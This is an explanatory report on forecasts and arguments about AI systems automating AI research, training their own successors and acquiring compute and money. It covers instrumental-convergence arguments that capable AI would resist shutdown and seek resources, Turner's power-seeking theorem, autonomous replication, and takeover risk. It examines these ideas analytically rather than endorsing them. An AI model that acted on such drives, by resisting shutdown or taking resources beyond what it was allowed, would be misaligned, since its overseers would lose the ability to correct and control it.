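# When AI systems might direct their own training and acquire their own resources: the evidence and the forecasts

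## What the transition is and what would count as reaching it

AI companies now use AI systems in much of the work of building new ones. The workshop report *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and notes that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is on the way. The transition, as this report uses the term, would be a further stage in which AI systems could direct their own training and obtain their own resources (computing power, money, access to other computers) without needing human help. Estimates of when it might come range from about a year to several decades, and much of the spread arises because people are dating different events.

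Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the engineering and research that produces new AI systems. If the new systems are better at this work and build still better ones in turn, the loop is called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes AI progress speed up sharply. The mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats an explosion as something the loop might produce under certain conditions.

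### The comparison with puberty

Some people compare the transition to puberty. According to *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the brain's reward and emotional systems tend to mature earlier in adolescence than the systems that support impulse control, long-term planning and the weighing of risks. The worry about AI is similar: systems could gain power over their own development, and over resources, before anyone knows whether their judgement deserves trust. The comparison is misleading in other respects. Puberty follows a biological schedule, whereas people choose how much computing power an AI system gets, whether it can spend money and whether it may start a training run. Parents also know roughly what an adult is like, but it is less clear what an AI system would be like after the transition. And a child remains one individual, while an AI company replaces one model with another,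 which is partly why Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to.

"Puberty" is not an established technical term in AI research. The nearest scholarly use is in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, where Amaral and Aschheim (2025) call today's language models "pre-adolescent" because they still take on almost any persona a user asks for. They predict a later phase in which goals and preferences become stable and hard to change from outside. A model could reach that phase and still be unable to train a successor. Describing AI in terms of growing up is a much older habit. *Formal Raising* (2026) traces it to Alan Turing, who proposed building a childlike program and educating it, and saw that the teacher might not fully understand what was going on inside the machine.

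Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay with a similar title, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In his essay, the adolescent is humanity. He takes the phrase from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence", and he doubts that human institutions are mature enough for the power AI will give them. The essay touches on the transition in one place, where Amodei writes that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that one generation of AI may be only one to two years from building the next on its own.

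### How a company builds a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Most are large language models, which are neural networks with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine how the model responds to an input. To build one, staff first gather enormous amounts of text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind of data to use. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more likely. This gives the model broad knowledge and, in Amodei's account, a range of humanlike "personas" absorbed from human writing. A large pretraining run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, with engineers on call to keep them working. This computing power is usually called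 compute, whether it goes into training models, running them or testing research ideas.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a job, so companies teach it to in a second phase called post-training. Much of this phase is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule marks each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People design these tasks. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a data company hiring a specialist in, for example, cross-border leveraged buyouts, who designs a mock workplace with documents and spreadsheets and sets the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these "environments" from an industry that invertedpassion values at $10 billion. Most of the compute goes into the attempts, since each one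 requires running the model, sometimes for a long time.

Companies also do much of their work on a model's values at this late stage. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin and colleagues (2025) object that this only adds values afterward as a correction. They want values built in from early in training, much as a child learns values while growing up.

Researchers run experiments before and between large training runs. A researcher with an idea for a better training method writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, compares them, and decides whether the idea deserves a larger test. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that give the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gains from such methods, so a company that doubles its chips and halves the compute it needs for a given result has four times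 as much effective compute. Chips used for experiments can't be used at the same time for large training runs or to serve paying customers, so it is valuable to choose experiments well. Researchers call the skill of choosing worthwhile problems and experiments research taste.

Teams evaluate the model throughout, scoring it on standard tests, looking for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, and advising on release. Evaluation usually needs far less compute than training, but it takes a lot of expert time, because a test is only useful if someone understands what a high score implies. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

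The real work is less orderly than this sequence. The research group Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks involved by stage of training but decided against it, because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, occur in every stage and others fit none. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US government database of occupations, instead divides more than sixty tasks into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run" alone covers watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping finished models available to users.

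### Which steps AI does and which people still decide

In Anthropic's early years, its staff wrote everything themselves. From 2023 they pasted in short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they had agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a computer to carry out a task over many steps. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, those agents now run code on their own and hand hours of work to other agents. In one case, training jobs started failing by the tens of thousands after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the failures to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. That work would normally have taken a person two to three days.

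Anthropic compares AI progress to a career. A new employee gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows under load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude now handles the middle kind of work. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

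Combining Anthropic's account with invertedpassion's gives roughly this division of labour in 2026:

| Step | What AI systems do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing practice tasks | Can help interview specialists and build the tasks | Which skills to train; what counts as success |
| Large training runs | Write most of the code; diagnose failures | Which design gets the compute, and when |
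| Experiments | Write, run and improve them; suggest next steps | Which problems matter; which results to trust; when to give up |
| Evaluation | Review code; grade the work of other AI systems | Whether a model is fit for release |

The boundary of automation is close to where specialists expected it. The researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* all said that automation over the following five years would centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Automation has already gone further in some cases. Anthropic reports that agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

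### Control of training and control of resources

The transition combines two kinds of control, and a system could have either without the other. Control of training means deciding what the next model learns and how, by choosing the data, writing the code, launching the training runs and correcting their course. Control of resources means acquiring and keeping compute, money and access. An AI system that designed its successor from start to finish on a company's chips, inside the company's data centre, would control training but not resources. An agent that earned money online and rented servers for copies of itself would control some resources but might be unable to train a better model. Researchers use the term "autonomous replication" for an AI system copying itself to new machines and keeping itself running without human help.

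An AI system's ability to direct its own training depends partly on its access to compute. Anthropic expects that if AI systems took over AI research completely, the pace of progress would depend on the supply of compute and on how fast the systems found more efficient methods. An AI system that controlled its training but not its resources would therefore still rely on people for compute, one of the main limits on its progress.

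Resources also include physical infrastructure. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which covers chips, the factories that make them, the machines inside those factories, and power plants. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and thinks it plausible within five to ten years. Renting a server falls far short of that. In an interview with Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she agrees that full self-sufficiency would come late and suggests weaker versions for policymakers to watch, such as how many people a given population of AI systems would still need, and whether those people would need expertise or could simply follow the AI systems' directions.

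### Ability, permission and inclination

Whether an AI system can do something, whether its operators allow it to, and whether it would try are separate questions that need different evidence.

Ability and permission may come at different times. Tests can establish ability, at least roughly. People give permission by granting a system a budget, a password or the authority to start a training run, and they can usually take it back. Cotra points out that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems as soon as they could just barely manage it alone, so that moment may well pass unnoticed. A company under commercial pressure could also hand work over too early.

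Inclination is the hardest to establish. Amodei argues that a large population of highly capable AI systems would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and he treats whether it would choose to as the key question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, also separates whether such systems could take over from whether they would choose to, though he thinks they would probably end up in effective control even without trying. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares AI to a tiger cub in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. The cub will be able to kill its owner when it grows up, so the owner should worry unless very sure that it will not want to.

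The transition is defined above by what AI systems are able to do, so they could reach it while their operators still approved every training run and purchase. A system's inclination to act alone matters most in that situation, where it could do so but lacks permission.

### A ladder of milestones

Several milestones lie between the coding assistants of 2025 and a completed transition:

1. AI writes most of the code at a leading AI company.
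2. AI measurably speeds up AI progress.
3. A leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones.
4. AI leads research, choosing the experiments and interpreting the results while people supervise.
5. AI designs and trains its successor unaided.
6. AI obtains compute and money unaided.

Obtaining resources is last on the list, but it does not depend on the research milestones and could come before some of them. For the full transition, AI systems must both produce a successor and obtain resources unaided.

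AI already writes most of the code at leading companies. Anthropic put Claude's share of the code it merged at more than 80% in May 2026. But progress does not increase in proportion to code output, because the steps that have not sped up limit the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If programming took half of a project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would take half as long, and better programming could not shorten it further. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck.

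Uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it, while the acceleration factor is how many times faster AI capabilities are improving than in a stated earlier period. Uplift can be large while the acceleration factor is modest if researchers then spend their time waiting for compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the acceleration factor at Anthropic at about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and thought AI assistance was probably responsible for most of the change. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Even so, it is reasonable to think that Anthropic has reached the second milestone.

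*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines Automated Coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tied the milestone to the leading AI company. The engineers might still be extremely valuable at that point, since the test only compares losing them with losing the AI. It is unclear who counts as a software engineer at a company where the same person writes code and picks experiments.

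Cotra extends the test to AI research as a whole and distinguishes three degrees. In her farming example, tractors have multiplied harvests, but output would still fall by 100% if every person stopped farming tomorrow. AI systems would reach what she calls adequacy in research when removing all the people would cut progress by less than 100%, even if progress became very slow. They would reach parity when losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people. They would reach supremacy when progress would speed up without people, as in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a computer.

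The phrase "trains its successor unaided" doesn't specify how fast. In Cotra's terms, AI systems at bare adequacy might satisfy it after years of wasteful effort, while AI systems at supremacy would do it faster than any company with a human staff. Any forecast of an unaided successor therefore needs to state a speed. Cotra's definition of full automation does this by requiring that the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff, though she admits that the figure is arbitrary. Epoch AI grades individual tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it needs little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request under supervision. On that scale, AI-led research would mean 4s in deciding and analysing, and an unaided successor would mean 5s almost everywhere. Epoch AI also allows that future systems might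 make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

Many disputes about dates are really about which milestone is meant. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for AI that can fully design and develop its own successor, and says this has not happened. invertedpassion says a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way, but the two disagree much more about the word than about the facts. People also disagree about what counts as "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically qualified. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, was among those who objected and asked for clearer milestones.

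A forecast date can depend more on the choice of milestone than on the evidence. Cotra estimates that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take. In 2026 she guessed that AI would reach adequacy in AI research within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. Which of two forecasters expects the earlier date can also depend on the milestone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected the Automated Coder somewhat sooner than Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, but a more demanding milestone somewhat later.

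## Arguments that capable systems would improve themselves and seek resources

Long before any AI system could write useful code, people expected AI systems to take over their own development. This expectation began with an argument about machines that design machines. Later writers argued separately that such machines would have reason to gather money and compute and to avoid shutdown. The first argument is roughly about control of training and the second about control of resources, and they rest on different assumptions.

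### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument then runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
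4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 1 is a prediction, and the other steps don't support it. Good guessed that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which describes today's models well. Step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 nearly follows from the definition, with one small gap, since a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to improve on itself. But people designed it, so a better designer should be able to improve on their design if there is any room for improvement, which gives one new generation.

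An explosion takes many generations, and it would follow "unquestionably" only under several conditions. If each generation is 10% better at design than the last, the machines are about a thousand times better than the first after 73 generations. If the gain halves each time instead (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. The time each generation takes matters just as much, since 73 generations take about six years at one a month and more than seven centuries at one a decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. Someone must also keep supplying chips and electricity, and must want the machines to do this work.

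Good assumed more than he needed to about the machine's abilities. A machine that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else could start the loop, and so could one that did only part of the research while people did the rest. This makes step 1 easier to believe, but not step 4.

Two philosophers tried to fill the gap. In 2010 David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined the rate of improvement as the effort put into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of progress. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold before month 18.

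### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), thinks neither attempt succeeds. He points out that Chalmers supports his principle with a single comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person. The comparison comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Bostrom relied on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and assumed that the effort behind it had stayed roughly constant, but economists have estimated that sustaining it took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

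Thorstad's own argument is mainly that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish in the shallows are caught first and each later catch takes longer. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with AI systems would not remove it. He also warns against assuming that a period of fast growth will continue indefinitely, as in a well-known 1960 model that projected an infinite world population in 2026.

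However, the drug figures measure output per unit of effort, and the loop would also increase the total effort. If AI systems multiply the amount of research faster than the problems get harder, progress still speeds up. Researchers would need measurements to tell which effect is larger, and they can at least use mathematical models to work out what to measure.

Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in compute brought roughly linear gains. He invited defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. The time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long they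 take humans, is now an obvious candidate, although it is not the same thing as intelligence.

Thorstad also argues only against the hypothesis that machines will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The transition requires only systems that can train a successor and earn enough to cover their own costs. He grants that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Someone could therefore accept his whole case against an intelligence explosion and still expect the transition fairly soon.

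### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a more basic objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that general intelligence does not exist and that a human mind is specialised for human life, as an octopus's is for its own. In his view, most of what people can do comes from their tools, books and institutions, and a bright child raised in the jungle would not invent any of these. Improving one brain would therefore achieve little. Otherwise, Chollet wrote, people with very high IQs would already have exceptional power over the world.

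Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is more orderly than an average of all possible worlds. After a coin has landed heads a thousand times, for example, it is sensible to expect heads again. He argued that a method that learns from such patterns will do well in a wide range of real situations, just as humans evolved on the savannah but can walk on the Moon. In response to Chollet's argument about human geniuses, he wrote that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people are little evidence of what a different design could do. He compared this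 to judging whether humans could build a rocket from the failure of the smartest chimpanzee to build one.

I find Chollet's argument from IQ weak for that reason, but the example Yudkowsky leans on most has its own problem.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, reached a level far above any human in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could play millions of games and learn from each. But an AI researcher has to wait for experiments to run, and the results are often ambiguous.

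Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. In an AI Podcast interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says it does not typically lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky concedes some of this in his reply. He guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster, which would still be an enormous acceleration. He also cites the exponential growth of the world economy as evidence that people find ways around bottlenecks, though steady exponential growth is much less than an explosion.

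The same disagreement continues over language models. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that friction and repetition will use up more and more of the added effort. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that one kind of friction, the shortage of training data, would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

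### Why almost any goal gives a reason to gain resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable AI systems would usually seek resources. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More compute would let it look further ahead, and money would buy more compute. It could not play if someone switched it off. So the robot has reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, although nobody gave it either goal. Omohundro also expected such systems to improve themselves and to protect their goals from alteration. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

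Bostrom developed the idea, which he called instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence*. He argued that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He also argued that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system would not necessarily have goals that people like.

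The argument shows that an agent has one reason to gain resources, but other reasons may outweigh it. A system asked to sort a list, for example, can finish before a second server would help. A system that cares about permission has a reason not to take resources it wasn't offered. The argument is strongest for open-ended goals that reach far into the future, where more resources nearly always help.

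Omohundro's drives to self-improve and to preserve goals can also conflict, because a more capable successor might not share the goals of the system that built it. A paper in Lawfare argues that this gives AI systems a reason not to improve themselves, which makes explosive cycles of self-improvement less likely than earlier accounts assumed, even if the systems become able to do the research. Human developers face much the same problem, since they cannot be sure what goals their next model will have. This reason would disappear if the system found a reliable way to pass on its goals, and it would matter little if people ordered the system to do the research.

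### Turner's theorem

Alexander Turner and co-authors gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, or state. A reward function assigns each state a number, its reward, and an agent following an optimal policy collects the most reward possible over time.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can go left, into a shutdown state that it can never leave, or right, into a room with three exits, A, B and C, each leading to a state where it stays for good. The agent is patient, so only the reward in its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy is to go right. With a thousand exits instead of three, shutdown would be best in about one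 case in a thousand.

Turner and co-authors define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards in the example are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the room has a power of 3/4. The general theorem covers environments with a certain symmetry, in which the options after one choice include a copy of the options after another. In these environments, the choice that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means most of the reward functions produced by shuffling any given function's rewards among the states.

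The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and that the agent can observe all of it and acts perfectly. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of perfect action in 2022, showing that many imperfect decision-makers have the same tendency, provided that changing a setting can redirect them towards many different outcomes. Neither result gives the probability that a particular AI system will seek power. Developers do not shuffle rewards at random, and they can highly reward a system for shutting down whenever a user asks. A forecast based on the theorem would require knowing which goals training produces.

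### Whether trained models resemble these agents

Turner himself became a prominent critic of treating trained models as reward maximisers. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that the training algorithm uses reward to adjust a model's weights, and that the model need not want reward. A person can know that cocaine would strongly stimulate the brain's reward system and have no wish to try it. Likewise, a model trained with rewards may learn a collection of habits rather than a goal of maximising a single quantity. Amodei similarly objects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the simple theory assumes a system fixed on one narrow goal, whereas real models inherit many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He still regards power-seeking as a serious risk.

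This weakens the prediction that models will seek resources for purposes of their own, but it has less bearing on two other reasons they might seek them. First, reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards finishing the job, and a model that obtains extra access or compute may finish more often. Second, people can supply the goal. A model with no lasting goals of its own that is told to maximize a business's profit has much the same reasons to seek resources as Omohundro's chess robot, for as long as the assignment lasts. Only tests and incidents can show how often models act on such reasons.

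### The comparison with human evolution

Alignment means getting an AI system's goals to match what its developers intend. In 2022 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, predicted a "sharp left turn", in which AI capabilities would suddenly extend to many new areas and alignment that had seemed to work would fail to extend with them. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and the abilities it produced eventually took people to the Moon. But people never came to want the spread of their genes above all else, and many use contraception. Soares and Yudkowsky think capabilities extend further than alignment because false beliefs lead to failures that expose them in every field, whereas nothing comparable corrects a goal that differs from the designer's.

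Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that the human jump in capability had a cause that AI training lacks. Most animals pass on their genes but not what they learn. Pope estimated that a human brain makes more than a billion small updates in twenty years, while evolution makes one per generation. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, he argued, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than it could through evolution. AI developers don't discard the results of billions of learning steps before each change in design, so they can't get a similar speedup by starting to keep them. Pope did think AI progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or refined their own training data, but he saw no reason to expect either process to follow the human pattern.

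The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes assessed both sides in early 2025. He agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and preferred to compare the human genome to the code that developers write and a human lifetime to a training run. But he thought Pope had explained only part of human progress. Human brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. People generate and share ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on those without any obvious limit. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without new data or larger brains. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning, and distinguishes it from both adding compute and automated AI research.

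AI systems could already learn autonomously where something outside the system could judge the results, such as the rules of chess or software that checks proofs. Byrnes argued that public language models could not do this in general, because they had no good way to select ideas and keep the improvements permanently. AI has since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, but mathematics has proof checkers, and there is no equivalent for military strategy or running a business.

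Pope argues that a system can teach itself wherever it is better at judging answers than at producing them, up to the limit of its judgement. Byrnes adds that human judgement improves with practice, even without correct answers to check against. Whether AI judgement can improve in the same way is probably the most important question they leave open. The question is closely related to the gap in judgement that Anthropic reports in its own models.

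Byrnes leans towards pessimism about alignment, but he accepts the optimists' point that knowing what one wants is easier than knowing how to get it. A person with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one, and an AI system might likewise keep good preferences as its abilities grew. He doubts that those preferences would survive if the system kept revising its own ideas and discovering options nobody had considered. He thinks evidence from models without autonomous learning cannot settle the question. He expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

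### Whether the loop needs a "self"

A system that learned autonomously would literally improve itself. But in an AI company, agents built on one model help to produce another, which is why Salvaggio asks about the "self". Each automated step replaces human judgement with some signal, such as a test that the code must pass, and the quality of the improvement depends on the quality of that signal. Salvaggio also notes that the agents are copies of the same trained model, and he expects their ideas to converge if they mostly learn from one another's output.

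The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require any single system to improve itself, because each system could design a better successor. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement also requires only a successor. MIRI made a similar point in its reply to Chollet: a hundred agents working together matter to outsiders in the same way as a single agent if their combined behaviour is coherent.

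This reply does not address Salvaggio's worry about convergence. Successors might stop improving if the signals that guide their training are poor, and finding out whether they do requires experiments. The lack of a lasting self also matters more to Omohundro's argument than to Good's. Omohundro's chess robot has reason to protect itself and gather resources because its goal lasts. If each model is replaced within months by another with somewhat different goals, it is less clear which system would accumulate resources, or for what purpose. The company would still have reasons to keep the loop going.

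### Why the arguments give no date

These arguments support conclusions about what AI systems would do under certain conditions, but not about when. AI systems will improve their successors if they become good enough at AI research, the gains do not shrink too quickly and someone supplies the compute. They will tend to seek resources if they pursue open-ended goals and nothing outweighs the advantage of having them. *The coming technological singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century. No such machine was built, but this does not affect his argument, because the date did not follow from its premises. Estimating a date requires figures for how fast research gets harder, how much AI contributes to it and how long each generation of systems takes.

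## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Since the 1990s, economists have used equations that weigh diminishing returns against growing research effort, and several groups have recently adapted them to AI. Most of these models start when AI systems can do all the research, and project what happens next if the supply of chips stays constant.

### A toy version

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy model of the feedback loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system does all the research and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two systems. The easiest ideas have been used, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four systems write in four and a half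 months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, while the number of systems only doubles.

If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Together they never take more than eight months, however many there are. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

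### The returns parameter

Researchers express this balance with the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. The total includes all the work since the field began. If r is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as efficient. The behaviour of the loop follows in four steps:

1. Efficiency grows as total effort to the power r. To double efficiency, total effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
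2. Because the total grows by this factor every time, so does the amount of new work that each doubling requires.
3. Once AI systems do the research on a constant supply of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number of them at work, and they get through the work twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. The table illustrates this with a first doubling of six months, which is about the pace at which Eth and Davidson thought AI software was already improving in early 2025.

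| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings | Sum of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1 | 100% | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60 months | No limit |
| 0.7 | 135% | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | 27 years | No limit |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take less than two years at r = 2 and about 27 years at r = 0.7. Close to the threshold, it would be hard to tell accelerating progress from steady progress as it happened. After two years, efficiency has doubled five times at r = 1.2 and four times at r = 1.

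### Why the infinite endpoint is not a prediction

When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the formula gives infinite efficiency at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date, called an asymptote.

The formula stops being realistic well before then. At r = 2, the fiftieth doubling would take about two-thirds of a second, which is too short for any useful experiment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year. The returns parameter must also fall eventually, because once software is as good as physics allows, more research cannot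 improve it.

Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit to lie just above the level of the first AI systems able to automate research. Humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and are probably not the cleverest possible. Training such an AI system would also probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. The formula could therefore describe an improvement of many thousandfold well and still be wrong to predict an infinite one, just as an exponential curve can describe a population well until food runs short.

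### The starting pace

The length of the first doubling can matter more than r. Eth and Davidson expect automation itself to shorten it to perhaps a month or two, because the chips that train a frontier model can then run an enormous number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That makes the chips equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones.

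Eth and Davidson warn that the first AI systems able to do everything a researcher does might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed over time.

If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year before progress slows noticeably. The same improvement takes two years if the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.2. The slowing process stays ahead of the accelerating one for nearly three years. Eth and Davidson compare the slowing process's first year to a year of overall AI progress at the 2025 rate, including the gains from more and better chips, but the systems being improved could already automate AI research. So a value of r below 1 is not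 very reassuring by itself.

### Where the equation comes from

The equation goes back to a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It splits r into two parameters. Lambda (λ) measures how much faster research goes when more people work on it at the same time, and economists usually assume it is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. r is λ divided by β, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, which matches the formula above when λ is 1.

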